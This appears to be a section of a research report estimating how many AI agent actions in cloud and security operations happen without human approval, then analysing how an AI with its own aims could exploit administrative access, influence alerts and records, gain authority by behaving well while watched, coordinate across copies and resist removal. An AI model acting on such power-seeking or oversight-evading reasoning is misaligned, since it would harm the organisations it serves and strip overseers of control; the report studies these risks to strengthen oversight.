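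An estimate depends first on what counts as an action. For example, an agent might run 20 searches and then restart a server after an engineer agrees. If searches count, the agent took 20 of its 21 actions, or 95%, without approval. If only changes to systems and closed alerts count, as in the definition of an unreviewed action, the agent took one action, which the engineer approved, so the share is 0%.

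Fixed rules also complicate the estimate. Kubernetes' autoscaler uses no AI, so counting its changes shows how automated a company is but little about its AI. Many systems also combine fixed rules with AI. For example, an agent might diagnose the payment fault and a fixed script might then roll back the release. It makes sense to credit each action to whatever chose it, in this case the agent.

The estimate also depends on whether approving a policy counts as approving every action under it. If it does, the share of unreviewed actions is close to zero almost everywhere, because someone turned the automation on or accepted a default. The stricter definition of review given earlier is more useful because it can reveal differences between companies.

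Finally, actions differ in importance. Restarting one of five copies of a program rarely matters, while isolating a payment server can stop a business. A weight for each kind of action allows for this:

share = Σ(n × w × u) ÷ Σ(n × w)

Here n is the number of actions of one kind, w is their weight, u is the fraction that nobody reviewed beforehand, and Σ sums over all kinds. If every weight is 1, the formula gives the unweighted share of actions that nobody reviewed beforehand. It covers actions that software chose or proposed and excludes changes that engineers make by hand.

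### One company, five answers

The numbers in this table are invented. They describe one month at a medium-sized company, and the weights are the average cost in dollars of a mistaken action.

| Kind of action | What chooses it | Number (n) | Unreviewed (u) | Weight (w) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoscaler changes and automatic restarts | Fixed rules | 500,000 | 100% | 1 |
| Blocking files and messages | Learned models | 20,000 | 100% | 5 |
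| Closing alerts | AI agent | 6,000 | 90% | 50 |
| Containing laptops and accounts | Learned models | 40 | 90% | 400 |
| Restarting services and rolling back releases | AI agent | 160 | 25% | 5,000 |
| Patching production servers and changing their settings | AI agent | 200 | 2% | 10,000 |

Suppose the last three kinds are the consequential changes, because a mistake could interrupt a service or lock someone out. With equal weights, the company's share depends on which rows count:

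| What counts | Actions | Unreviewed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every automatic action | 526,400 | 525,480 | 99.8% |
| Actions chosen by learned models or agents | 26,400 | 25,480 | 96.5% |
| Actions chosen by agents | 6,360 | 5,444 | 85.6% |
| Consequential changes chosen by learned models or agents | 400 | 80 | 20% |
| Consequential changes chosen by agents | 360 | 44 | 12% |

All five answers are correct. The 20% also depends on leaving out closed alerts. If they count as consequential, the 20% becomes 86%.

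Applying the dollar weights to all six kinds of action gives a share of 30%. This figure depends on guesses about rare events, although it looks more objective than the others. If a bad patch costs $1,000 on average instead of $10,000, the share rises to 57%. The share can also change when the AI does nothing different. For example, a sales weekend that doubled the autoscaler's work for the month would raise it from 30% to 39%.

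### What the security surveys measured

The figure most often used to answer the question comes from Darktrace, whose software can respond to attacks without approval. With the research firm AimPoint Group, it surveyed 1,540 security leaders and practitioners in 14 countries in October and November 2025. Respondents described the AI in their SOC as follows:

- 14% said it can act independently, including taking some remediation actions.
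- 70% said it can act with human approval.
- 13% said it only makes recommendations.
- 2% said it plays no role in decisions, and 1% weren't sure.

The answers varied by job, with 18% of CISOs but only 9% of threat analysts reporting independent action. Darktrace suspects that executives overestimate how advanced their organizations are. Analysts may also underestimate independent action, since a vendor's default settings could isolate laptops without their noticing. Most respondents held leadership roles, so the overall figure of 14% is closer to the executives' answers.

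Darktrace also found that 74% of respondents were limiting AI's autonomy until its output became easier to explain, while 89% said they already had good visibility into its reasoning. At least 63% therefore said both. Either they want much better explanations than they have, or they are limiting autonomy for another reason. Darktrace benefits from the first interpretation because vendors can sell explainability.

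The SANS SOC survey measured the use of AI but not human approval of its actions. Crowley's figures add up to 79% of respondents using AI or machine learning, with or without a defined workflow. The most common approach, at 38%, was to use vendors' products without customizing them, and another 20% built their own tools. If an analyst asks a chatbot whether an alert is harmless and closes it on the chatbot's advice, a person has approved the closure, though the AI may have made the decision. Informal use like this may leave no record to count later.

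The *SANS 2025 Detection and Response Survey* (Lemon, 2025) found that 13% of organizations had fully integrated automated response into their operations, 66% had done so partly and 15% not at all. The fully integrated share was 16% in 2024. Lemon attributes the drop to caution about false positives and business disruption, but the sample was only about 300 people, so a three-point change could be chance. Among large enterprises, the fully integrated share was 24% or more.

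The 13% covers automation of any kind. When Lemon asked how organizations automated the step from detection to response, 76% named predefined playbooks and 36% named machine learning. A SOC that runs everything through fixed playbooks could therefore be in the 13% without using AI. The 13% also doesn't measure trust, because Lemon asked what organizations had integrated, and a team may lack the staff or money to integrate automation it trusts. OPSWAT's vendor summary, *SANS Detection & Response Survey*, nevertheless presents the result as showing that few organizations trust fully automated response. SANS will present the 2026 edition of the survey on 9 December, according to its *SANS 2026 Detection and Response Survey Report* (2026).

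ISACA (2026), a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, asked more than 3,400 people about human oversight of AI at work. Its results were:

- 36% said humans approve most AI-generated actions before they happen.
- 26% said humans review selected decisions afterwards.
- 11% said humans step in only when alerted to a problem.
- 20% didn't know.

ISACA concludes that much of this activity seems to lack human oversight. The results fit that conclusion, but respondents who don't know how oversight works may have colleagues who do. The poll also covered all workplace AI, so an "action" might be a drafted email. ISACA sells AI courses and credentials, so it has a reason to emphasize gaps in governance. The poll's most relevant finding for live systems may be that 56% of respondents didn't know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident.

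Vendors can also present the same market as nearly autonomous or barely automated. In *Building a Trusted Autonomous SOC Beyond Human Scale*, a post for the security-software company Splunk, Mitra cites research by the analyst firm Omdia in which 56% of organizations expected to achieve a fully autonomous SOC within three years and 84% described their current approach as AI-assisted or AI-augmented.

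### What the cloud surveys measured

For cloud and IT operations, the closest survey figure comes from Dynatrace's *The pulse of agentic AI* (2026), which reports that humans verify 69% of agentic AI decisions. The other 31% is not necessarily the share of actions taken without human approval. Dynatrace also describes the result as more than two-thirds of respondents having humans validate decisions, so the 69% may be a share of companies. Verification can also happen after the action. Only 47% of respondents listed human review of outputs among their ways of validating agents, which is hard to reconcile with people verifying most decisions in advance.

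Dynatrace also describes full autonomy imprecisely. In the report, 13% of organizations are building only autonomous agents, 23% only supervised ones and 64% both. On its website, Dynatrace (2026) says that 13% "use" fully autonomous agents. Those organizations may not be using them yet, since a company may build an agent for months before letting it act, and the 64% may use autonomous agents too. Dynatrace sells monitoring software and recommends more monitoring as the way to build trust in agents.

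*Intelligent Operations*, a Microsoft-sponsored white paper from HBR Analytic Services, cites a June 2025 study by the consultancy ISG that counted systems rather than actions. The study found that 25% of agentic AI systems could operate fully independently and 45% only advised people. Excluding the advisory systems, which take no actions, 45% of the rest could operate fully independently. The study also covered finance and marketing, but IT operations accounted for 52% of the uses.

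The same white paper cites a survey of 406 IT leaders by 451 Research. Companies used generative AI in IT operations more for monitoring (50%) than for configuring systems (35%) or provisioning them (23%). This fits the audit, in which only two of 22 research systems could make changes, and suggests that much of the AI in cloud operations has little opportunity to take consequential actions.

### Why 14% of respondents is not 14% of actions

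Darktrace's 14% is a share of people, each describing a whole SOC. Converting it into a share of actions requires knowing how many actions AI takes or proposes in each SOC and how many of them go ahead without approval.

Darktrace's finding that 14% of SOCs let AI act independently is consistent with very different shares of actions taken without human approval. If 100 SOCs each have 100 AI-chosen remediation actions a month, and the 14 that let AI act independently allow only five of theirs without approval, then 70 of 10,000 actions, or 0.7%, are unapproved. But AI may take many more actions where it doesn't need approval. If those 14 SOCs each have 1,000 unapproved actions a month, while the other 86 approve 50 each, the unapproved share is 14,000 out of 18,300, or 77%.

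The 86 may not be fully supervised either, because some probably also run automatic containment that their answers leave out. The same problem affects the 7% in the SANS AI Survey who called their AI fully autonomous.

The 14% measures independent remediation, the 13% from SANS measures integrated automation, and the 13% from Dynatrace measures the kinds of agent that companies build, so their similarity is a coincidence.

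### Counts from logs

Logs avoid the guesswork in surveys, but the public figures mostly cover other kinds of work or leave out the denominator. The largest count is in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Anthropic took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through its programming interface. In a tool call, an agent uses another program, for example to run code or send a message. Anthropic's model Claude then classified each call from its context:

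- 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval.
- 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way.
- 0.8% appeared to be irreversible.

The 73% figure for calls with human involvement is an upper limit, because manual checks found that Claude sometimes marked calls as having human involvement when they had none. At least 27% of the calls therefore appeared to have no human involved. The share without individual approval could be much higher, since a person who assigns an agent a task and then leaves may count as being in the loop. However, customers may review an agent's work in systems that Anthropic can't see.

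Anthropic doesn't report how many of the roughly 8,000 irreversible calls in the sample had a human involved. About 270,000 calls in the sample had no human involved, so the published totals would fit if people were involved in all of the irreversible calls or none of them.

The sample also provides little evidence about operations. Software engineering accounted for nearly half the calls, and many calls probably read or edited files without touching a live system. Two groups of calls were more relevant to operations. On scales from 1 to 10, Claude gave automated system-health monitoring an average of 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk. Deploying fixes and patches to production web applications averaged 4.8 for autonomy and 3.6 for risk. Customers seem to give agents more freedom to monitor a system than to change it, as 451 Research also found.

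Human involvement fell as work got harder, from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical when there are many steps. If this holds in operations, a long investigation of an unfamiliar outage would get less step-by-step review than a routine restart, even though the agent is more likely to be wrong about the outage.

Experience had a similar effect among users of Claude Code. New users let it run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Anthropic, which sells these agents and argues against rules that would require approval for every action, interprets this as a shift from approving actions to monitoring them. Monitoring may work well for code, which a programmer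 can test before release, but in a live cloud an interruption may come too late to prevent damage such as the deletion of a database. The data predate Anthropic's decision to make an automatic check the default in Claude Code, so manual approval is probably less common now.

Microsoft has published counts for cloud operations, but not the totals needed to calculate a share. *How we build and use Azure SRE Agent with agentic workflows* (AbdulAziz, 2026) reports that the agent handled more than 35,000 incidents "autonomously" inside Microsoft in nine months. Elsewhere, Microsoft describes these incidents as "mitigated" and says it has deployed more than 1,300 agents. If all the agents had run for the full nine months, each would have handled an average of about three incidents a month.

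It isn't clear how many of the 35,000 incidents involved an unreviewed change, because AbdulAziz's post also describes human approval checks, and an agent can handle an incident just by investigating it and proposing a repair. In a Microsoft demonstration, the agent fixed a database connection and stopped runaway programs with "minimal human intervention—just approval clicks", so both repairs count as reviewed under the stricter definition.

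Microsoft's network team reports a higher figure. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes agents that diagnose and repair faults in routers, switches and other network equipment. They resolve more than 90% of well-understood failures in supported categories without human intervention. Malik doesn't say what share of all incidents those failures make up. The agents would resolve about 27% of all incidents alone if that share were 30%, and about 63% if it were 70%. The team gives agents more authority over a category of incident as their record improves and automatically withdraws it if failures rise, so the share of incidents resolved without human intervention could change from month to month.

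Azure also has a system called Brain, which models the health of the whole cloud. According to Microsoft's *Meet Brain* (2026), it can automatically declare outages, notify affected customers and pause harmful software releases. Microsoft says that Brain automatically notified customers in a "substantial majority" of the outages it covered in the past year, but gives no number. Microsoft also doesn't say how many releases Brain paused, which would be more useful here because a pause changes what happens in production.

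### Ranges for cloud and security work

The ranges in this table are judgments based on the evidence above and on what the products can do by default. High confidence means about a 95% chance that the true share lies in the range, and low confidence means about 60%. Each action counts equally.

| What counts | Cloud operations | Security operations |
|---|---|---|
| Every automatic action, including fixed rules | Above 99% (high confidence) | Above 95% (high confidence) |
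| Consequential changes chosen by AI agents | 5–40% (low confidence) | 5–30% (low confidence) |
| Consequential changes chosen by learned models or agents | No useful range | 50–95% (low confidence) |

The first row is the safest estimate because routine automation, such as autoscalers, restart checks and file blocking, runs constantly and almost never requires human approval. These figures would have been nearly as high before companies had AI agents.

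For cloud agents, AWS's approval requirement lowers the estimate and Azure's Autonomous mode raises it. ISG's 25% and the 31% that remains after subtracting Dynatrace's figure from 100% fall inside the range, but neither measures actions. The range applies to ordinary customers. Malik's results suggest that the share on providers' own networks may be well above it.

The table has no range for learned models and agents combined in cloud operations because the share would depend almost entirely on which of the models' changes count as consequential. If every memory limit that Google's Autopilot adjusts counted, for example, the share would be close to 100%.

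In security, agents and learned models need separate estimates. When learned models are included, the share of actions taken without human approval would fall to 50% if people approved as many AI-proposed containments each month as Microsoft's attack disruption carries out on its own, which is tens of thousands. That is possible, since 70% of Darktrace's survey respondents say their AI acts with approval, but nobody has published the number of approved containments. The estimated range for agents alone is lower because most SOCs that use them still leave remediation to people.

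The last two rows exclude closed alerts, for which even a wide range would be a guess. Some triage agents are allowed to close alerts and others aren't, and neither Microsoft nor Google publishes how many alerts its agent has classified as harmless.

### Log fields that would settle it

A company could calculate its own share from a month of logs if each entry had these fields:

| Field | Why it matters |
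|---|---|
| Kind of action and risk class | Separates searches from changes, and restarts from deletions |
| Number of machines, accounts or alerts affected | Shows whether one command restarted one server or 400 |
| What chose the action: a rule, model, agent or person | Credits the agent when a script carries out its decision |
| What permitted it: an individual approval or a standing policy | Separates reviewed actions from merely authorized ones |
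| Approver's identity, and whether it belongs to a person | Exposes scripts that approve requests automatically |
| Times of the request, the approval and the action | Shows whether approval came first and how long it took |
| Result: success, rollback, human override or reopened alert | Helps set the weights |

Azure's and AWS's agents already record much of the information needed to estimate this share. Malik's system gives each agent its own identity, sorts actions into four classes from read-only to destructive, and tracks how often people override the agents and how often repairs are rolled back. Joining records from different products is the hard part, because an incident may start as an alert in a SIEM, pass through an agent and end with a command from the endpoint console.

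If a company published n and u for each kind of action, readers could apply their own weights. Publishing how long approvals took would also help, because people with approval fatigue may approve changes without reviewing them. In the invented company, people approved 316 of the 360 consequential changes that agents proposed, which gives an unreviewed share of 12%. If half of those approvals took less than five seconds and don't count as review, the share is 56%.

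## Why the defensive and administrative position matters strategically

An attacker has to break into a network before doing anything there, but AI agents that work for administrators and security staff already have access. If an AI system had aims of its own, or if someone secretly directed it, it could use that access without having to break in. The size of this advantage depends on what the agents are allowed to do, how many organizations they reach and how easily people can remove them.

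### Powers of the position

| Power | Ordinary use | Why it matters strategically | AI that has some of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid credentials | Restarting a server or disabling an account | The network already accepts the holder's commands | AWS's and Azure's operations agents |
| A view of the whole network | Finding a fault or an intruder | The holder knows which machines matter and what depends on them | Most operations and triage agents, usually for one organization |
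| Influence over records and alerts | Sorting alerts and writing reports | Managers learn about the network mainly from these | Microsoft's triage agent |
| Control of updates | Fixing flaws and adding detection rules | One update can reach every customer | Little public evidence of any |
| Locking others out or restoring service | Containing attacks and repairing outages | The holder affects who can work during a crisis | Microsoft's attack disruption and Azure's operations agent |

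The powers are more useful in combination. An agent that can roll back only the payment service has valid credentials but very little reach, and one that can read every log has wide reach but can't change anything. An agent that worked for both security and operations would hold several of these powers.

The ability to restore service is a source of power, though it is easy to overlook because it sounds harmless. During the AWS outage of October 2025, many customers had to wait for AWS's engineers because nobody else could repair the system. Anyone in that position could decide which customers get service back first, or ask for something in return for restoring it.

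### The argument in four premises

1. AI agents hold some of these powers on live systems.
2. They use many of them without a person approving each action.
3. A few providers and models serve a large number of organizations.
4. Removing the agents becomes costly once an organization depends on them.

If all four premises are true, an AI system with its own aims would start inside many organizations and be hard to remove. The first alone is enough for it to start inside. The second affects whether anyone would stop it in time, the third how many organizations it could harm, and the fourth how long it could stay.

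None of the premises shows that any AI system has such aims, so that claim needs a separate argument. A person who directed the agents, such as a dishonest employee of the company that supplies them, would gain the same advantage even if the AI had no aims.

An AI agent that already has access to a company's systems has a head start over an outside attacker. If an outsider needs five independent steps to reach the company's payment records, and each step works 80% of the time, the outsider succeeds 0.8⁵ ≈ 33% of the time. The agent might need only the last step, and would then succeed 80% of the time.

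| Chance that each step works | Outsider, five steps | Insider, one step | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 50% | 47 points |
| 80% | 33% | 80% | 47 points |
| 95% | 77% | 95% | 18 points |
| 99% | 95% | 99% | 4 points |

The position therefore matters most to a system of moderate skill. The calculation also covers only one attempt by the outsider. With three independent attempts, an outsider at 80% per step would succeed at least once 70% of the time, although each failure could alert the defenders. An insider has more to lose from a failure, because the organization can revoke its access.

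### From access to power

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), defined a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other resources large enough for an AI to dominate the world. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that whether a lead is large enough depends on the holder's circumstances. A technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough now. Domination may also require much more than the ability to destroy things, because the holder has to withstand later attacks.

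Administrative access to computers falls well short of that standard. The faulty CrowdStrike file did billions of dollars of damage, but people repaired the machines by hand, and no one gained lasting power over them. This access could still help an AI system acquire other things it would need, such as computing capacity, money and information.

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives a fuller account of how this might happen. Carlsmith is concerned about systems that outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what they would gain by having power over people. He argues that companies will have strong incentives to build such systems, and that it will be much harder to build ones that never seek power in unintended ways than ones that merely seem safe enough to use. Some of them might then seek power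 and permanently disempower humanity. In 2021 he put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later he raised it to more than 10%.

Carlsmith says that people could lose power to many competing AI systems as well as to a single system that takes over the world. He also says that a system seeking power might not get it. A system skilled at hacking, for instance, would face the defenses of its own time, which other AI systems might have strengthened. The money a system could obtain depends partly on its starting position, he says, and automated infrastructure is easier for AI to control than infrastructure that needs human labor. An operations agent starts with access to infrastructure that is already largely automated.

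His account of deployment also fits this work. A company won't keep an agent that obviously misbehaves, so the agents that gain authority will be the useful ones. Microsoft's network team, for example, gives its agents more authority over a kind of fault as their record improves. This is sensible if the agents' mistakes are unintentional, but a system that behaved well only while it had little authority would build up the same record.

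In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano suggests a slower process, in which training may produce systems that try to expand their own influence and could eventually cause a sudden breakdown. He worries that people could come to depend so much on automation that they couldn't recover if many systems failed together. That failure could come during a serious cyberattack, when an organization most needs its security agents.

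*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that people could lose their influence over important social systems through incremental AI development, even without hostile AI, a breakdown, or any single transformative advance. A security team might reasonably let an agent close phishing reports this year, disable accounts the next, and later help write the policy on what agents may do. The team could end up unable to run the network without the agent, though nobody chose that outcome.

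*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes scenarios of this kind, which it says assume that technological progress continues uninterrupted while people gradually lose power. Cloud operations give some reason to doubt that agents' authority will grow so smoothly. Amazon made peer review mandatory for production access after the Kiro incident, but within a year, in August 2026, it let its operations agent make changes for the first time.

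*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario by a group of forecasters, follows an American company, OpenBrain, that builds AI to speed up AI research and stay ahead of China. Copies of a later model, which has its own aims, come to run the company's everyday cybersecurity. Staff who grow suspicious of the model then struggle to imagine containing it, because it already does much of the company's containment work. The scenario illustrates how an AI's defensive position could matter, but because it is fiction, it can't show how likely this is.

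### Do the premises hold?

The first premise is partly true. Agents can search security data, close alerts and repair cloud services, but most have only a few of the powers in the table, and usually within one organization. The evidence is weakest for agents' control of updates, the most far-reaching power. Even in security, learned models rather than agents carry out much of the automatic containment.

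The second premise is true of learned models and less clearly true of agents. This report estimated earlier, with low confidence, that 5–40% of the consequential changes agents choose in customers' clouds happen without anyone approving them individually. Even if the share is high, most of those changes might be restarts, which are of little use to anyone seeking power.

Market data support the third premise for cloud computing. Haranas (2026), in *Cloud Market Share Q3*, reports estimates by Synergy Research Group for the third quarter of 2026, when organizations spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure:

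| Provider | Share of spending |
|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services | 26% |
| Microsoft | 19% |
| Google | 16% |
| Alibaba | 4% |
| Oracle | 4% |
| SpaceX/xAI | 3% |
| Anthropic, CoreWeave and Salesforce | 2% each |

The three largest cloud providers together held 61% of the market in 2026. They had 63% a year earlier and 61% in 2023, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025), so the market isn't becoming steadily more concentrated. But it has grown so fast that their 61% share rose in value from about $41 billion a quarter in 2023 to $102 billion in 2026, and far more now depends on the same three companies.

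These shares measure spending, so AWS's 26% share does not give an agent in one customer's account authority over other customers' accounts. The endpoint market is also concentrated. By one measure, six vendors received just over half of its revenue in 2022.

Cloud market shares also do not show which language models the vendors' agents use. Several vendors could build their agents on the same model, so a customer that buys from three of them may depend on one model developer. The cloud and model markets have also begun to overlap. Anthropic has entered Synergy's top ten cloud providers, and OpenAI has about 1% of the cloud market.

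The fourth premise, about the difficulty of removing agents, has the least direct evidence, and the difficulty probably differs widely between kinds of work. In the earlier example of an operations team, an agent resolved 81 of 100 incidents a year. At Google's average of six hours per incident, people would need 486 hours a year to handle those incidents themselves, roughly a quarter of one engineer's working year. A team could absorb that work if its engineers still knew how to do it.

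The SOC with 10,000 alerts a day would find it harder to remove its agent, which cut the analysts' checking from 1,667 hours a day to 85. Without the agent, the SOC would need about 200 more analysts on eight-hour shifts to check every alert by hand. In practice, it would go back to fixed rules and leave many alerts unread, as SOCs did before they had agents. The organization could still remove the agent, but it might miss more attacks, and managers might hesitate to take that risk because of a vague suspicion.

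### Narrow access and rival systems

Customers limit which of their systems each agent can access. A copy of a model that works for a hospital has no credentials for a bank, even if the hospital and the bank use the same cloud. AWS's agent spaces similarly separate access between teams. To gain power over many organizations, the copies would have to act together or gain access to something the organizations share.

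This is a strong objection to the idea that one agent could quietly take over the internet, but a weaker one to the concern about a fault that all copies of a model share. Copies with the same hidden tendency could act on it in similar circumstances without communicating, much as millions of computers crashed in 2024 because they had received the same file. Carlsmith adds that copies may be able to coordinate much better than groups of people.

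Competition between vendors provides another check. A company might use Microsoft's cloud, CrowdStrike's endpoint software and a model from a third developer, and each vendor could notice misuse of the others' products. If two systems each miss 10% of harmful changes and their mistakes are independent, only 1% get past both, but 10% still do if the systems run on the same model and miss the same changes. Buying from two vendors therefore helps only if their systems fail in different ways, which is hard for a customer to find out.

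In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader case against the strategic argument. They distinguish a system's capability from its power to change its environment, and argue that people can limit that power even as capability grows. They favor familiar engineering methods such as restricted access, monitoring and fail-safes, and expect organizations to adopt AI slowly where mistakes are dangerous.

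Much of the evidence from this field supports Narayanan and Kapoor's case. AWS requires approval for each cloud change its agent makes, and no respondent in Prophet Security's survey gave AI full unsupervised autonomy. But vendors sometimes determine how quickly their customers adopt automation, as Microsoft did when it turned automatic containment on by default. Approval is also a weaker limit than it looks if reviewers miss most dangerous commands, as they did in Anthropic's test. Restricted permissions fit the case better because they work even when nobody is paying attention.

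### Stronger defenses and the value of being inside

Agents in this position also help the people they work for. They can find faults and contain intruders faster than humans can, which makes it harder for a hostile AI, or anyone else, to get in. An organization that refused to use them might be less safe overall.

Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe considered how such benefits change as both sides invest more, in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019). They argue that in some contests, including the search for software flaws, extra investment by both sides helps attackers at first and defenders later. A simple formula shows why:

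usable flaws = N × a × (1 − d)

Attackers can use only the flaws they find that defenders haven't found and fixed first. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders independently find the same share of them. If each side finds 10%, attackers can use nine flaws on average. If each finds 50%, they can use 25. At 90% the number falls back to nine, and at 99% it is about one.

The formula assumes that the two searches are independent and that defenders fix everything they find. If attackers and defenders each find 90% of the flaws, but defenders fix only half of what they find, attackers can use about 50% of the total.

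Better software also does little to stop someone who already has valid credentials. As defenders fix more flaws, breaking in from outside gets harder, so inside access becomes relatively more valuable. Stronger defenses are therefore a reason to shift some attention from outside attackers to whoever runs the defenses.

The opposite objection is that a far more capable AI could break in without holding a defensive or administrative position. One test gives this some support. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a corporate network in three of ten attempts. On average it completed 22 steps, compared with 16 for an earlier Claude model. AI's hacking ability has improved since then.

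The simulated networks had no active defenders, however, so the three successes probably overstate what Mythos Preview could do against a working SOC. A system that succeeded 99% of the time at every step would gain only a few percentage points by starting inside the network. Starting inside helps most at middling levels of ability, which systems will pass through before they reach 99%, if they ever do.

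### Switching an agent off

An organization can in principle end an agent's advantage at any time by revoking its credentials or no longer paying for it. AWS did something similar in October 2025 when it disabled its faulty DNS automation worldwide, which shows that big companies can turn off important software when the reason is obvious.

A less obvious problem would be harder to act on. Carlsmith contrasts two cases. In one, a laboratory sees an AI system trying to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts the system down. In the other, the system has already copied itself onto an unknown number of computers. He also argues that early failures, which he calls warning shots, may not be enough. Companies might correct the behavior they saw without solving the underlying problem, or carry on because their competitors do.

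Some attacks now take only minutes, so an organization that turned off automatic containment during one might lose more than it gained. An organization that suspects its AI agents therefore needs another way to run its defenses for at least a few days.

The problem is more serious when an agent administers the systems it runs on. A customer's agent runs on a provider's machines, and the provider can shut it down even if the customer can't. If the provider's own agents managed the permissions, the logs and the machines they ran on, the people trying to stop those agents would depend on systems the agents managed.

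Operators have faced a similar problem without AI. In the October outage, AWS's server-management software depended on the database that had failed, which slowed the recovery. The usual remedy is for a small group of people to keep the off switch, an independent copy of the logs and the means of restoring service outside the systems that the agents administer. Keeping these safeguards separate costs money, and they may go unused for years.

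AWS's operations agent already refuses to alter the permission boundaries that restrict it. Microsoft's network agents repair equipment inside Azure, where Microsoft also runs AI services, so they may sometimes maintain infrastructure that AI depends on. This is very different from the situation in *AI 2027*, because people at Microsoft still decide how much authority the agents have.

### Early access for defenders in 2026

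In 2026, AI developers began giving selected defenders their strongest hacking models before anyone else, so that the defenders could find and fix flaws before attackers had equally good tools. Anthropic called its program, Project Glasswing, a step toward a "durable advantage" for defenders.

| Date | Developer and model | Who got access |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview | About 50 organizations |
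| 2 June | Anthropic, the same model | About 150 more |
| June | OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol | A vetted few |
| August | OpenAI, GPT-5.6-Cyber | Approved users, as OpenAI split its program into Blue and Red tiers |
| 6 October | Anthropic, several models with reduced safeguards | Vetted security teams, in three tiers |
| 5 November | OpenAI, GPT-6 Cyber | A small number of approved customers at first |

Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing in June (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). OpenAI limited its June preview at the US government's request, according to Mascellino (2026) in *OpenAI Reveals GPT-5.6 Sol Cybersecurity Model, Restricts Early Access*. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* covers the August tiers. In *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, Shao (2026) attributes the limits on GPT-6 Cyber to concern that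 it could greatly increase cyberattacks if the wrong people had it. OpenAI says in *GPT‑6 Cyber* that it trained the model to stay within the scope that researchers authorize.

A defender's access tier greatly affects what they can do. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports a test of 50 hacking tasks on Claude Opus 5.5. Safeguards blocked all 50 tasks for ordinary users, 46 for the lowest tier of vetted defenders, and none for the next tier, where the model completed 34.

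Mosk tested whether early access helped by comparing the first large companies in Glasswing with Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic's terms exclude. Relative to those firms, the companies with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, and they fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by 0.9 percentage points, from a starting rate of 1.4%.

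The share in that last result fell because more flaws were disclosed, while the number exploited didn't change. If attackers exploit 14 of 1,000 disclosed flaws one year and 14 of 2,500 the next, the share falls from 1.4% to 0.56%. Mosk's evidence suggests that the extra disclosures didn't lead to more attacks, but it doesn't show that attacks fell. He also notes that a vendor's fix protects users only once they install it.

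Other counts differ widely. According to The Hacker News, Anthropic says that Glasswing found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and that its scans of open-source software found another 5,500 by October. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports an analysis of Anthropic's public ledger by Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck. Garrity counted 5,276 confirmed, unique flaws in the ledger by November, of which maintainers had fixed 217, or 4%.

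The ledger probably covers mainly the open-source scans, since its total is close to 5,500, while the 129,000 comes from a survey of partners. Large companies have staff to fix their own products, but open-source programs often depend on volunteers, and some of the reports waste the volunteers' time. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, examined 34 of the 45 reports he received and found that 19 described no vulnerability. As early as May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) said that the limit on progress was now how fast people could verify, disclose and patch flaws.

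Defenders' lead may also be short. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) found that a model anyone can download could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update. Even when defenders find a flaw first, attackers can exploit it before the fix reaches users. This makes control of updates more important and gives vendors a good reason to automate it.

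### Whose advantage?

Glasswing's first partners included AWS, Microsoft, Google, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which already run many other organizations' clouds and defenses. Early access made their products safer and also widened their lead. Four kinds of holder could benefit from the position, and different things would limit each of them:

| Holder | What it could influence | Main limits |
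|---|---|---|
| An AI system | Whatever its customers permit it to do | Separate customers, restricted permissions, people who can remove it |
| The model's developer | How the model behaves and who gets it first | Customers control the credentials and can change models |
| A cloud or endpoint vendor | Its own service, and updates to every customer | Contracts, courts and the loss of customers if it abuses their trust |
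| A state | Companies that must obey its laws | Courts, foreign providers and customers who can leave |

Those who hold this position can have conflicting interests. An AI system with aims of its own would threaten its developer, and a government could order a vendor to do something that harms the vendor's business. A safeguard against one holder may also help another. For example, moving all authority from a vendor's agents to a few employees would limit a misaligned AI but give a dishonest employee more power.

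The advantage to a state is the easiest to see in the 2026 evidence. The three largest cloud providers are American, as were all the large companies Anthropic first chose for Glasswing. Companies controlled from China or Russia couldn't join. Mosk compares the exclusion to an export control, although a private company imposed it, and concludes that it makes software more secure in some countries than in others.

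The asymmetry has limits. A Chinese company that uses Windows benefits when Microsoft fixes a flaw, provided the company installs the update. Chinese firms also have capable models of their own, and anyone could download the model in Lee's test. A government that used its country's cloud providers against foreign customers would give those customers a strong reason to leave, though moving a bank's systems to another provider could take years.
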